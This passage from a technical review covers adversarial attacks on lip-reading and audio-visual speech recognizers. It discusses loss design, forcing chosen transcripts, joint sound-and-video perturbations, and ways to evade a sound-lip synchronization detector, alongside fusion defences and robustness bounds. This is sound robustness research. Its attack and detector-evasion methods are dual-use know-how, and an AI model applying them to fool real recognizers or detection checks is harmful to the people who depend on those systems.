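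|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1 |

In a targeted attack, the two probability-based losses can start with very different gradients. Suppose the correct word among LRW's 500 has a probability of 0.999 and the other 499 share the rest equally. The attacker's chosen word then has a probability of about 0.000002. The gradient of that probability with respect to the word's logit is about as small, so raising the probability directly is very slow at first. But the cross-entropy loss for the chosen word has a gradient of size 1 − 0.000002, or almost exactly 1. Logits therefore have a large advantage over raw probabilities in targeted attacks, but at the start they have hardly any over cross-entropy.

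How much the size of the gradient matters also depends on the algorithm. Sign-based methods take the same step even if every value in the gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its size. When the model chooses between only two words, a word's probability depends only on the difference between its logit and the other word's. A sign-based attack therefore takes the same step whether it lowers the probability or the difference, apart from rounding errors.

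The size of the gradient matters much more in an attack like Carlini and Wagner's, where a constant c weighs the loss against a penalty for distortion. If the loss is based on probability, the gradient is 0.001 when the model gives its answer a probability of 99.9%, and 0.25 when that probability is 50%. A value of c large enough to start the attack is therefore about 250 times too large near the decision point, and allows far more distortion than necessary. If the loss uses logits instead, one value of c can work throughout the attack.

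Rounding can also affect sign-based attacks. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1, which makes p(1 − p) zero. With a single rival word, this happens once the correct word leads by about 17 logits. The gradient then loses the part that would lower the correct word's score and keeps only a tiny part that would raise the rival's. Attacking the logits instead of the probabilities also avoids this problem.

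Lowering the correct word's logit on its own isn't enough, though. If a perturbation lowers all 500 logits by 10, every probability stays the same and so does the answer. What matters is the margin, the correct word's lead over its closest rival:

margin = z_y − highest z_j among the other words

An untargeted attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. A targeted attack must raise the chosen word's logit above all the others, as in the loss Carlini and Wagner used for each frame of sound.

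Using logits should therefore help most on clips where the lip reader is very confident, and in attacks that balance success against distortion. It should help less when two similar-looking words are already close in probability. If the correct word has a probability of 0.55 and its rival 0.40, the gradient of the probability is about 0.25, which is large enough for any of the methods.

### From single words to sentences

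In *LipNet*, Assael, Shillingford and colleagues (2016) trained an early model that read whole sentences from the lips, using the CTC loss and GRID's six-word commands. LipNet got 95.2% of words right for speakers it had seen in training and 88.6% for new ones. It mostly confused sounds within the same viseme, meaning sounds that look alike on the lips.

An untargeted attack on such a model can succeed by changing a single letter in the transcript. In "set blue with B seven again", replacing B with P produces another valid command that looks the same on the lips. This is one error in six words, a word error rate (WER) of 17%, so the share of sentences with any error can be very high while the WER remains modest.

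A targeted attack has to change much more. To turn the command into "place red by A one soon", the attacker must replace every word. The target fits within CTC's length limit, because it needs only 24 frames (23 characters and a blank between the two o's in "soon") and a three-second clip has 75. But every character has to score highest in at least one frame, in the right order, with no extra characters between them.

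The type of decoder affects how errors spread. With CTC, a mistake in one letter doesn't directly cause a mistake in the next, although frames share information in the encoder. With an attention decoder, as Oghbaie and colleagues describe, one wrong output can affect all the later ones, so errors accumulate. This helps an untargeted attacker, who may need to cause only one early mistake. It can also help a targeted attacker whose sentence is fluent, because once the first few words are in place, the decoder's bias toward likely word sequences favours the rest. With an unlikely sentence, the attacker would have to overcome that bias at every word.

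The sound attacks suggest that CTC doesn't stop a white-box attacker, since DeepSpeech also uses it. They don't show how large the pixel changes to a video would have to be. A lip-reading model has less information than one that uses sound, and its output is often a guess, which may make it easier to fool. But it has learned to connect mouth shapes with words, and some target transcriptions may need features that small pixel changes can't easily produce.

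Researchers have paid little attention to attacks on lip-reading models. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), a survey of threats to audio-visual models, lists no adversarial attacks on lip reading in its tables, though the tables are incomplete because they omit FATALRead. The survey includes a backdoor attack on AVSR, tested on LRS2, a collection of sentences from BBC programmes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker needs access to the training process and interferes with it so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a particular trigger. An attack like FATALRead changes only the video.

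### What this means for models that also hear

A successful attack on a lip-reading model shows that small pixel changes can manipulate the output of its visual encoder. Many AVSR systems contain a similar encoder, so an attacker could probably manipulate that too, but the final transcript also depends on the sound.

In the simplest kind of fused model, the model scores each word separately from the sound and the video, then adds the two scores. Suppose the sound puts the correct word 6 points ahead of its rival and the clean video adds 2 more. An attack on the video turns its 2-point lead into a 5-point deficit. A model using only the video would now choose the wrong word, but the fused model would still choose the right one by 1 point. If background noise cut the lead from the sound to 3 points, the same attack, with the same effect on the video encoder, would make the fused model choose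 the wrong word by 2 points. Real recognizers combine features in more complicated ways, so altered video features can also change how much the model uses the sound.

Lip video adds little to clean sound on LRW, as on LRS3. Oghbaie and colleagues list a word classifier that scored 82% on LRW from lip video alone, 97.7% from sound alone and 98% from both. A model like this could lose its video and still recognize nearly every word, if it had learned to ignore a bad stream. An attack on a lip-only model doesn't show whether a fused model has learned this.

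Wrong video can do more harm than uninformative video. *Read My Lips* (2026) tested this without any adversarial perturbation. In its system, a lip reader and a language model pass a transcript to a generator that also receives the sound and the lip video. The researchers replaced the correct lip video with natural footage from elsewhere in the same video, in which the speaker said none of the relevant content words. For comparison, they froze the mouth on its first frame, which removed the lip information without adding a conflicting message.

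In the first part of the test, the generator still had the transcript from the correct lips, so any loss had to arise in the generator. When the lip reader also received the wrong lips, the loss under severe noise grew again, with a reported figure of +40.9 points (confidence interval 35.0 to 48.6). The false lip movements could now cause errors through both the transcript and the generator. Comparing an attacked video with a frozen mouth would be just as useful in tests of adversarial attacks on AVSR, because it would separate errors caused by misleading lip movements from those caused by the loss of lip information.

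## What happens when sound and lip video are attacked together?

An attacker who changes both the sound and the lip video leaves the recognizer with no clean stream to rely on, and needs to shift the score less through each stream than when attacking that stream alone. In the previous section's simple model, the sound puts the correct word 6 points ahead and the lips add 2. An attacker limited to the video has to overcome the whole 8-point lead by changing the video, but one who can change both could take 6 points from the sound and a little over 2 from the video.

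The most detailed published test of joint attacks on speech recognizers is *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, which Ma, Petridis and Pantic posted in 2019 and revised in 2021. They mainly wanted to detect attacks, but first they needed working ones, which they made against a word classifier trained on LRW and a sentence transcriber trained on GRID. All the attacks were white-box and changed both the sound and the video.

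### The recognizers

The design came from a paper the same three researchers had written six months earlier, *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Ma, Petridis and Pantic, 2019). They studied how recognizers perform when speakers raise their voices and exaggerate their lip movements, as people do in noisy places.

The video encoder's first layer processes five frames at a time, or a fifth of a second. An 18-layer image network then processes each frame, and two recurrent layers pass information forwards and backwards through the clip. The sound encoder processes the raw waveform, sampled 16,000 times a second, in 5-millisecond windows of 80 samples. A new window starts every four samples, or a quarter of a millisecond, so each sample enters about 20 windows. Further convolutional layers and two recurrent layers follow, and averaging then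 reduces the output to the video's frame rate.

Each encoder produces 256 numbers per video frame. The model concatenates the two sets, runs the resulting 512 numbers through two more recurrent layers and outputs a probability for every character at every frame. Because the recurrent layers run in both directions, a change anywhere in the clip can affect any character. The model doesn't convert sound to frequency features, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through that step, as Carlini and Wagner did with DeepSpeech.

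The researchers trained each encoder separately, froze both while they trained the fusion layers, and then trained the whole network together. They mixed babble into much of the training sound, at levels from 6 decibels (dB) below the speech to 15 dB above it. They only randomly cropped and mirrored the video, so the training included no misleading lip movements. If the attacked models were trained the same way, training on babble did not prepare them for computed perturbations.

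*End-to-end Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Petridis, Stafylakis and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier, closely related classifier for single words. It gives every frame a probability for each of the 500 words and picks the word with the highest average. The lips added almost nothing to clean sound but became useful as babble got louder. Compared with sound alone, they added 3.9 points when the babble was as strong as the speech and 14.1 points when it was 5 dB stronger. An attack on both streams removes this backup, because it perturbs the lip video too.

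### Attacks on single words

Before any attack, Ma and colleagues' word classifier was right 97.20% of the time. They tried every combination of three sound budgets (256, 512 and 1,024) and three pixel budgets (4, 8 and 16). With the one-step gradient method, accuracy fell to between 10.40% and 38.27%, depending on the budgets. With repeated steps it fell to 0.07% or less for every combination. (That is the figure in the paper's table. The text gives 7%, which would still be a collapse.)

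Guessing at random among 500 words would be right 0.2% of the time. If the table is correct, the attacked classifier did worse than that. This makes sense because the attack, unlike ordinary noise, is designed to lower the correct word's score.

Even the smallest budgets were enough for this. At the smallest sound budget, the perturbation was quieter than the speech by about the amount that Carlini and Wagner compare to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room.

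The accuracy figures don't measure how bad the mistakes were. Petridis and colleagues point out that LRW contains many words that differ only slightly, such as "America" and "American", or a singular and its plural. An untargeted attack that swaps one for the other counts as a complete success, though a reader of the transcript might hardly notice. Kurakin and colleagues raised the same concern about image classifiers, which can mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore targeted the class that the model rated least likely for the image, so that every success was a gross error. Ma and colleagues did not do this for words, but their attacks on sentences are a harder test of the same kind.

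### Forcing a chosen sentence

For GRID, Ma and colleagues adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack and tried to make the transcriber output one of ten chosen commands. Depending on the budgets, the transcript matched the chosen command exactly in 2% to 77% of attempts and came close, with a word error rate (WER) below 50% against that command, in 42% to 100%.

Luck explains little of even the lowest result, though it could account for some of the near misses because GRID commands have so few options. The command word, colour, preposition and adverb each have four choices, the letter has 25 and the digit has ten, so two random commands share 1.14 words on average. A WER below 50% requires at least four of the six words to match, which happens in about 1% of random pairs. Allowing three wrong words would raise this to about 8%.

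The large gap between exact and partial success is roughly what one would expect, since exact success requires six correct words in a row. If an attack got each word right 52% of the time, independently of the others, it would produce the whole command in 2% of attempts but at least four correct words in 38%, close to the 42% that Ma and colleagues report as their lowest partial result. On the same assumption, an attack with 77% exact success would get each word right about 96% of the time. Errors in a real transcript are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that even the weakest attacks controlled much of the output.

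Carlini and Wagner forced the chosen phrase every time on DeepSpeech, which uses sound alone. Comparing their results with those of Ma and colleagues doesn't show whether lip video made the latter's transcriber harder to control, because Ma and colleagues attacked the video too and the two experiments had different rules. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful at any loudness, while Ma and colleagues required it to stay within a fixed budget. Ma and colleagues also allowed far fewer rounds. Some of the failures might have become successes with more rounds or a larger budget.

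GRID may also make targeting easier than in ordinary speech. A transcriber trained only on GRID commands learns to produce little besides sentences in that pattern, and the commands chosen as targets fit it. Picking one of GRID's 64,000 possible sentences takes about 16 bits, compared with about 9 bits for one of LRW's 500 words. Ma and colleagues did not try to force an arbitrary sentence from a recognizer with an open vocabulary, which would mean choosing among vastly more possibilities.

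### Did the sound or the video do more of the damage?

Ma and colleagues varied the two budgets separately, so their results include cases where they reduced one and kept the other at its maximum.

| Attack | Both budgets at maximum | Less sound change | Less video change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step on LRW: accuracy left | 10.40% | 32.80% (sound budget cut to a quarter) | 15.20% (video budget cut to a quarter) |
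| Targeted on GRID: exact matches | 77% | 36% (sound budget halved) | 66% (video budget halved) |

On LRW, cutting the sound budget restored 22.4 points of the classifier's accuracy, while cutting the video budget restored only 4.8. On GRID, halving the sound budget weakened the attack by 41 points, compared with 11 for halving the video budget. In both cases, reducing the sound budget had about four or five times the effect of reducing the video budget.

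The pattern on LRW holds at small budgets too. Accuracy was 32.80% with the smallest sound budget and the largest video budget. It never exceeded 38.27% under any combination, so reducing the video budget as well can't have raised accuracy by more than 5.5 points.

One explanation is that the classifier relies mostly on sound. Petridis and colleagues' related classifier gained only 0.3 points when lip video was added to clean sound. If lip video affects the output so little, corrupting it slightly less shouldn't change the result much.

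This explanation is weaker for GRID, where the best lip readers make very few errors on familiar speakers. The recognizer in the Lombard paper was much worse at lip reading, with a WER of 25.59% for familiar speakers and 27.66% for new ones, but it was trained on a different and far smaller set of GRID-style recordings. The explanation also depends on how well Ma and colleagues' transcriber could work from the lips alone, which the joint attacks don't show.

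Another possible explanation for the LRW result is that the video attack had already done nearly all the damage it could at a pixel budget of 4. Raising the budget to 16 would then add little, even if the video mattered a great deal. The one-step method behaved this way on Kurakin and colleagues' image classifier up to a budget of 32, and all of Ma and colleagues' pixel budgets fall within that range. The sound budgets may have been in a range where larger changes still did more damage.

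The sound and pixel budgets are measured in different units, so cutting both to a quarter may not weaken the two halves of the attack equally. The cut makes the sound perturbation 12 dB quieter and lowers the pixel budget from 16 to 4.

The table is suggestive at most, because every run perturbed both streams, and comparing a large video attack with a small one can't show what would happen with no video attack at all. Runs with the video budget at zero, and others with the sound budget at zero, would have shown what each attack does alone. Chen and colleagues tested sound-only, video-only and joint attacks separately in their work on active speaker detection. If a sound-only attack on LRW had left accuracy near 15%, the altered video would have been almost unnecessary, but if accuracy had stayed at 80%, altering the video would have been essential, even if the exact video budget mattered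 little.

The repeated attacks on LRW can't fill this gap, because accuracy was too close to zero throughout to show differences between budgets. Even if differences had appeared, any extra damage from a larger pixel budget could have come from the sound, because the pixel budget also set the number of steps and so limited how far the sound could move. That limit is why some rows for different sound budgets are identical, as an earlier section explained.

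Kurakin and colleagues devised the rule for the number of steps for images changed by one pixel value per step. With small budgets, it allows a quarter more steps than a pixel needs to reach its limit, which leaves some room for changes of direction. The same margin would give 20 steps for sound changed in steps of 64 with a budget of 1,024. Ma and colleagues took 20 steps only with their largest pixel budget.

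An attacker could also go further than Ma and colleagues did, so their results don't set an upper limit on what a joint attack can do. The speaker detector that Chen and colleagues attacked has three outputs during training, for sound, for video and for the two combined. Their "training-aware" attack raises the loss of all three at once, and they consider it more dangerous than an attack on the final output alone. Recognizers trained in stages, like the one in the Lombard paper, also start with a separate output for each stream. An attacker who had those outputs could try to corrupt each encoder separately as well as the joint transcript.

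### Can a mismatch between sound and lips give the attack away?

Ma and colleagues proposed detecting these attacks by checking whether the sound and lip movements were in sync. They computed a synchronization confidence score for each clip and treated a low score as a sign of an attack, because they expected the added noise to weaken the correlation between the two streams. They found that this method detected attacks effectively on both the LRW and the GRID models.

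It is a little surprising that this works, because an adversarial perturbation doesn't change what the speaker says or when the lips move. To a person watching, the sound and the mouth still match. The synchronization score drops because the perturbation also disturbs the network that computes the score, even though the attacker designed the perturbation for a different network. A synchronization checker that ignored small changes as well as people do would not flag the clip.

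A check that depends on accidental disturbance is vulnerable to an attacker who knows about it. Mishra, Gupta and Gupta (2021), in *DARE*, took up this possibility with a targeted attack on a recognizer and a detector together. (The name stands for "Deceiving Audio-Visual speech Recognition model".) The general recipe for attacking two networks at once is to add their losses:

minimize J( F(x_a + δ_a, x_v + δ_v), t ) + λ · D(x_a + δ_a, x_v + δ_v)

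F is the recognizer, t the chosen transcript and J the loss for that transcript. D measures how suspicious the detector rates the clip, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The limits on each sample and pixel stay the same. If the attacker has the parameters of both networks, backpropagation gives a gradient for each, and every step follows their weighted sum.

Fooling the recognizer can conflict with fooling the synchronization detector. Brightening a certain pixel may bring the transcript closer to the target but also make the lips look out of time with the sound. Fooling both networks can then take a larger perturbation than fooling the recognizer alone, or fail at perturbation budgets where the simpler attack works. But the detector usually flags a clip only when its score crosses a threshold, so the clip doesn't need to be perfectly synchronized. The attacker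 can keep the score just short of being flagged and use the rest of the budget to change the transcript. Qin and colleagues used the same idea to hide noise from listeners, by penalizing only the part they could hear.

The detection results of Ma and colleagues are therefore evidence of how well the check works against attackers who ignore it. Judging it against attackers who know about it would require comparing how often an attack fools the recognizer alone with how often it fools both networks, at the same budgets.

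A retracted paper on such checks is easy to confuse with Ma and colleagues' because the titles are almost the same. According to *Retraction Note* (Ramadan, 2022), the journal withdrew "Detecting adversarial attacks on audio-visual speech recognition using deep learning method" after an investigation left its editor without confidence in the results. Ramadan disagreed with the retraction. Genuine follow-up work is scarce. The 2025 survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* lists no adversarial attack on AVSR in its summary table, although Ma and colleagues' paper and *DARE* were both out by 2021.

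Newer checks compare sound and lips in finer detail, but they are designed to detect fake videos. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) compares the speech with the motion of the mouth to find clips in which someone has replaced the words or regenerated the lips. Its method was right 95.8% of the time on average across its main test scenarios, and 82.8% of the time on fakes from a generator not used in training. The tests did not include compression or noise in the sound.

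In those fakes, the lip movements don't match the voice, so a better checker can detect more mismatches. In an adversarial clip, the lips and voice still match each other, but the transcript matches neither. If the speaker says "set blue with H seven again" and the recognizer outputs "place red by A one soon", comparing the voice with the lips will not expose the error. A checker would have to compare the transcript with the sound or the lips, using a second model that the same perturbation doesn't fool.

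## Why can one attacked stream overrule a clean one?

A recognizer with clean lip video should be able to transcribe speech correctly even when the sound is attacked, for the same reason that two witnesses are usually more reliable than one. If each witness misremembers the colour of a car one time in ten, independently of the other, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred.

An attacker chooses which stream to corrupt and what false evidence it will carry, so the errors are not random. Many fused models have no separate step for deciding which stream to rely on when the two conflict. They combine the evidence from both, and the stronger evidence determines the output, even if it comes from the attacked stream. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) found that standard models could fail when only one input was attacked, even if the clean inputs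 were enough for a correct answer. A model with three inputs did not necessarily do better than a model that had only the attacked one.

### Adding up the scores

The simple model adds each word's scores from the sound and the lips. Suppose the right word leads its closest rival by 4 points in the sound and 1.5 in the lips, for a total margin of 5.5. If an attack changes the sound margin from 4 to −6, the total becomes −6 + 1.5 = −4.5, and the recognizer outputs the wrong word even though the right word still leads in the lip scores.

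If these are the only two candidates, the softmax function turns the margins into probabilities:

| Input | Sound margin | Lip margin | Total | Probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both streams clean | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| Clean lips alone | – | 1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Attacked sound alone | −6 | – | −6 | 0.2% |
| Attacked sound, clean lips | −6 | 1.5 | −4.5 | 1.1% |

A lip reader would probably have got this word right, but the fused model assigns almost all of its probability to the wrong answer despite having the same lip evidence.

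Bayes' rule justifies adding the scores if the two streams make independent errors and each score correctly reflects the strength of its evidence. The attack breaks the second condition. A margin of −6 would normally mean that the sound strongly favours another word, but here it results from the attacker's perturbation.

In general, if m_a and m_v are the clean margins from sound and video, and the attack lowers one of them by s, the right word survives as long as

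s < m_a + m_v

The attack in the example shifts the sound by 10 points, well over the limit of 5.5. Without the lip video, the limit would have been 4, so the clean video adds only 1.5 points to the shift the attacker needs.

The condition has to hold for every rival word, and the lip margin varies widely between rivals. Clean video of someone saying "bat" may add several points to the margin over "seven", but it adds almost nothing to the margin over "pat", which looks the same on the lips. To make the system output "pat", the attacker therefore has to overcome little more than the margin from the sound.

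### Capping what a stream can contribute

One possible defence is to limit each stream's influence. Suppose the sound can contribute at most 1 point in either direction, while the lips count in full and favour the right word by 1.5 points. Even under the strongest attack on the sound, the total can't fall below −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the system still picks the right word. An attack on the sound alone will fail whenever the clean lip video favours the right word by more than the sound's cap.

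This cap makes attacks on the video easier, though. If an attacker moves the lip margin to −6, the sound can add only 1 point, and the right word loses by 5. Capping the lips too doesn't solve the problem. To withstand any attack on one stream, the other must have the higher cap, and they can't both have it. Equal caps give a tie at best. With only two streams, no fixed pair of caps can protect against an unlimited attack on either one.

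Caps also reduce accuracy on clean input. If the lip video gives the wrong word a 2-point lead and the sound gives the right word a 4-point lead, an uncapped model picks the right word. With the sound capped at 1 point, it picks the wrong one. This would happen often, because lip readers make far more mistakes than recognizers that use clean sound.

Averaging the two streams' probabilities limits how much each stream can contribute, because no probability can exceed 1, but with two candidate words it always picks the same word as adding the scores. When the streams disagree, both methods pick the word favored by the more confident stream.

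A model can instead weight the streams differently for each clip, as some robust fusion layers are designed to do. If the weights add up to 1, the sound in the example must get less than a fifth of the weight for the lip video to determine the result, because at exactly a fifth the two streams cancel out (0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 1.5 = 0). But if the weights depend on the input, a perturbation can change them too. *SoundBreak* tested this on VideoLLaMA2, a model that answers questions about videos with sound. A perturbation designed only to increase the model's attention to the sound turned 56% of its correct answers on one dataset into wrong ones, although the video was clean.

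### From scores to the size of a perturbation

The condition above concerns scores, but an attacker's budget limits changes to the input. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, connected the two for a network that has a separate encoder for each stream, concatenates their outputs and applies a linear classifier. In such a network, each word's score really is a sum of a sound part and a video part. Leaving aside a constant, the smallest change to the sound that can alter the answer is at least

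(m_a + m_v) / (c_a · τ_a)

Here τ_a is the sound's sensitivity, the most its evidence can change per unit of perturbation, and c_a is the classifier's weight on that evidence. For an attack on the video, the numerator stays the same and the denominator becomes c_v · τ_v.

Suppose that one unit of perturbation can shift the score by at most 5 points through the sound and 2 through the lips. With a total margin of 5.5 points, the answer is safe against changes smaller than 1.1 units to the sound alone or 2.75 units to the video alone. If the attacker can change both, the maximum shift per unit becomes √(5² + 2²), or about 5.4 points, and the safe size falls only to 1.02 units. In this example, an attacker who can already change the sound gains little from changing the video as well.

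The formula also suggests why training can leave a fused model with little protection. Training increases the total margin, regardless of how much each stream contributes. Once the model assigns the right word a probability of 99.9% from the sound alone, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero, so the lip encoder learns little more from that clip. Yang and colleagues argue that a model therefore comes to rely on the stream that is easier to learn from, giving it a large weight while the other stream's margin stays small. If the stream it relies on is also sensitive to small changes, attacks on that stream become especially effective.

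Two other papers derive similar limits. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, assume the model makes a separate prediction from each stream and averages the scores with weights that add up to 1. Their derivation uses the same weights before and after the attack, so it doesn't cover a perturbation that also changes the weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGG*, allow any number of streams. Their limit for an attack on one stream is the total margin divided by twice that stream's sensitivity. The factor of two comes from assuming the attack can lower the right word's score and raise the rival's by the full amount at the same time.

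All three results guarantee that small enough perturbations will fail, but they don't show that larger ones will succeed. The guarantees are weak for long inputs because they limit a perturbation's overall length (the square root of the sum of its squared changes), while most of the attacks in earlier sections limit each value separately. Changing all 48,000 samples in three seconds of sound by ε gives a length of about 219ε, so a guarantee that holds up to a length of 1.1 covers changes of only about 0.005 per sample.

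Sensitivity is also hard to measure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues estimated it from their encoders' gradients and calculated an average safe size of 0.073 for a plain concatenation network that recognizes actions in videos. That figure is not a strict guarantee, because the estimate can miss inputs on which the encoder is more sensitive. Most speech recognizers also have recurrent or transformer layers after the fusion step, which let one stream change how the model uses the other. The sum is a good guide to what can go wrong in these recognizers, but the formulas don't apply to them.

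### Attacking one branch or the whole model

An attacker can compute a perturbation of the sound in two ways. The first uses only the sound branch, either a sound-only recognizer or the fused model's sound encoder, and the attacker then feeds the perturbed sound to the fused model along with the clean video. The second, described earlier, computes the gradient through the whole fused model with the clean video in place, to find changes to the sound that work despite the unaltered lip video.

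The difference can be large. Suppose the speaker says "bat". "Vat" sounds similar but looks different, because the teeth touch the lower lip. "Pat" looks the same. The right word might then have these margins:

| Rival word | Sound margin | Lip margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "vat" | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| "pat" | 4 | 0 | 4 |

For an attacker who uses only the sound branch, "vat" is the easier target. A shift of 3.5 points makes a sound-only recognizer output "vat", but "bat" still leads by 2.5 in the fused model. A researcher who tested only this attack would report that the clean lip video had completely restored the word. An attacker working through the fused model would aim for "pat" and succeed with a shift of just over 4. The lip video therefore raises the shift an attacker must exceed from 3 points to 4, although a test using only the sound-branch attack would put it at 6.

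A model is robust if it withstands the most harmful change within the budget, and only an attack through the whole model searches for that change. A successful branch attack still shows that the fused model is vulnerable, but a failed one may have targeted the wrong weakness. Even a failed branch attack shows what would happen if an attacker didn't know that the recognizer also used video.

An attack through the whole model can also fail because the search for a perturbation was poor. *SoundBreak* compared several objectives on VideoLLaMA2, each with a single perturbation for all clips. Lowering the probability of the correct answer, which requires gradients through the whole model, flipped only 10.27% of the correct answers. Changing the sound encoder's output as much as possible, without considering the answer, flipped 89.12%, and combining all six objectives flipped 96.03%. The size of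 the perturbation doesn't explain the gap between the first two attacks, since the less successful one distorted the sound more. Even in the encoder attack, the perturbation was slightly stronger than the original sound. The task was answering questions, so the percentages are weak evidence about transcription. But someone who had tried only the first objective would have concluded that the clean video protected the model well. A careful test would try several objectives on each clip and count the clip as safe only if all of them failed.

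### The single-stream theorem

Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*, proved that there is a clip on which changing one stream makes a fused network give the wrong answer, even though the change is too small to fool a model using that stream alone. Adding a clean stream makes such a clip easier to attack.

The proof covers a two-class network that adds the scores from the two streams, and it starts with a clip on which the streams already disagree. Suppose the sound stream scores the right word 4 points above the wrong one, while the lip stream scores the wrong word 1.5 points above the right one. The fused model then picks the right word by 2.5 points. A large enough perturbation would reduce the sound stream's margin from 4 to zero. If the score changes continuously as the perturbation grows, the margin must at some point equal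 0.75, half the lip stream's margin for the wrong word. At that point the sound stream alone still picks the right word, but the total is 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75, so the fused model picks the wrong one.

In the proof's other case, the lips' error on a clip is larger than the sound's margin, so the fused model gets the clip wrong without any attack. The proof counts this as a successful attack with a perturbation of zero, although nothing has changed the answer.

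The theorem is correct for this simple network, but it needs only one suitable clip to exist, so it would hold even if only one clip in a million in a dataset were suitable. It also doesn't cover clips on which both streams favour the right word, where the clean stream makes a simple additive network harder to attack. Li and colleagues suggest that fusion may distort the boundary between classes, much as the McGurk effect distorts what people hear, but the proof uses plain addition and doesn't depend on any distortion.

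In speech recognition, attacks on sound probably often meet the theorem's condition. On LRS3, USR 2.0 makes about 20 times as many errors from the lips alone as from the sound alone, so it must often misread words from the lips that it recognizes correctly from the sound. The opposite case, in which it recognizes a word from the lips but not from clean sound, must be rare. In experiments, the success rate of single-stream attacks varies widely. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of videos of human activities, attacking only the sound lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 85.6% in Li and colleagues' own network. In the network that Tian and Xu attacked, the same kind of attack with a different attack budget lowered accuracy from 72.42% to 3.87%, while a model that used only the clean video reached 66.08%.

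### How much do recognizers rely on sound?

If attacking the stream a speech recognizer relies on more is more dangerous, it would help to know which stream that is. *Dr. SHAP-AV* estimated this for six recognizers with Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

The players here are the short stretches of sound and video features that the encoders produce. The researchers replaced features with zeros, restored them one at a time in random order, and recorded how much each one changed the log-probability of every token in the model's own transcript. They then averaged these changes over many random orders. The audio share is the sum of the average changes from sound features, ignoring plus and minus signs, divided by the same sum for all features. If each stream in the additive example were treated as one feature, the audio share would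 be 4/5.5, or 73%.

On clean speech from LRS3, most of the recognizers had an audio share of 63% to 73%. The share fell as the researchers added babble, but most models still had an audio share of about 39% to 46% when the babble was 10 decibels (dB) stronger than the speech, which is ten times the power. The researchers call this a persistent audio bias and suspect that the decoders' attention layers keep using the sound features regardless of their quality.

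Four of the recognizers had versions for LRS2, the collection of BBC sentences. Their audio shares were:

| Recognizer | Clean | Babble as strong as speech | Babble 5 dB stronger | Babble 10 dB stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4% | 62.2% | 52.7% | 46.0% |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9% | 57.3% | 48.8% | 42.7% |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 88.3% |

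Auto-AVSR's audio share hardly changes with noise on either LRS2 or LRS3. It combines the streams with a small network whose learned weights stay the same however noisy the sound is. Whisper-Flamingo relies on sound much more on LRS2 than on LRS3, where its audio share fell to 40% in the loudest babble. The researchers attribute this to its video encoder having been fine-tuned on LRS3 but not on LRS2. The same design can therefore differ greatly in how much it relies on each stream, depending on its training.

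The researchers also tested the models on clean speech from LRS3 with one stream removed. Removing the video barely changed the word error rate (WER), but removing the sound raised it ten- to a hundredfold for most models. The four models that had trained only with both streams together almost stopped working, while AV-HuBERT and Omni-AVSR, which had also trained on lip reading, performed better. A recognizer that can't read lips without sound can't rely much on the video when the sound is attacked.

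The shift towards the lips may not help much against an attack. For Llama-AVSR on LRS2, babble as strong as the speech lowered the audio share by only 3 points. Adversarial perturbations are often 20 or 30 dB quieter than the speech, so if the shift depends on how loud the noise is, a recognizer would treat attacked sound as almost clean. Mistakes didn't seem to trigger the shift either. With babble 10 dB stronger than the speech, Omni-AVSR had an audio share of about 45% both on clips it transcribed well and on clips it transcribed badly. The study included no attacks, so it can't show how the shares would change under one.

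A high audio share also doesn't mean that a model is easy to attack through the sound. Two additive models with margins of 4 for the sound and 1.5 for the video both have an audio share of 73%. If the strongest perturbation within the budget shifts the sound's score by 3 points in one model and by 10 in the other, the first still outputs the right word and the second doesn't. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the audio share reflects how much the model uses the sound, while an attack's success also depends on how sensitive the sound encoder is. The method can't measure that sensitivity because it removes features after the encoder has computed them.

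Removing the sound is also much milder than falsifying it. In the example, zeroing the sound features reduces the sound's margin from 4 to 0, so the lips give the right word, whereas the attack reduces the margin to −6. Because the method ignores signs and is applied to the model's own transcript, right or wrong, a high share can mean that the sound is informative, that it is misleading, or only that it makes the probabilities fluctuate. An audio share of 40% in loud babble therefore does not mean 40% trust in the sound.

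### Attacks on active speaker detection

Chen and colleagues measured what happens to TalkNet when an attacker changes only the sound, only the video, or both. TalkNet uses voices and faces to decide whether the person on screen is speaking in each video frame, but it doesn't transcribe words.

They randomly picked 450 clips that TalkNet classified correctly, half of them with the person speaking, and ran white-box attacks on the model using projected gradient descent. This was the stronger, training-aware version of their attack, which also uses TalkNet's separate outputs for sound and video. They measured performance by mean average precision, which reflects how well the model ranks speaking above non-speaking.

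| Attacked stream | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sound only | 99% |
| Video only | 77% |
| Sound and video | 65.2% |

Attacking the sound alone barely lowered the score, but adding that attack to the one on the video lowered it by another 12 points. In the additive model too, two shifts can together exceed the total margin even if neither does alone. A stream that seems safe when attacked alone can therefore still help an attacker who changes both.

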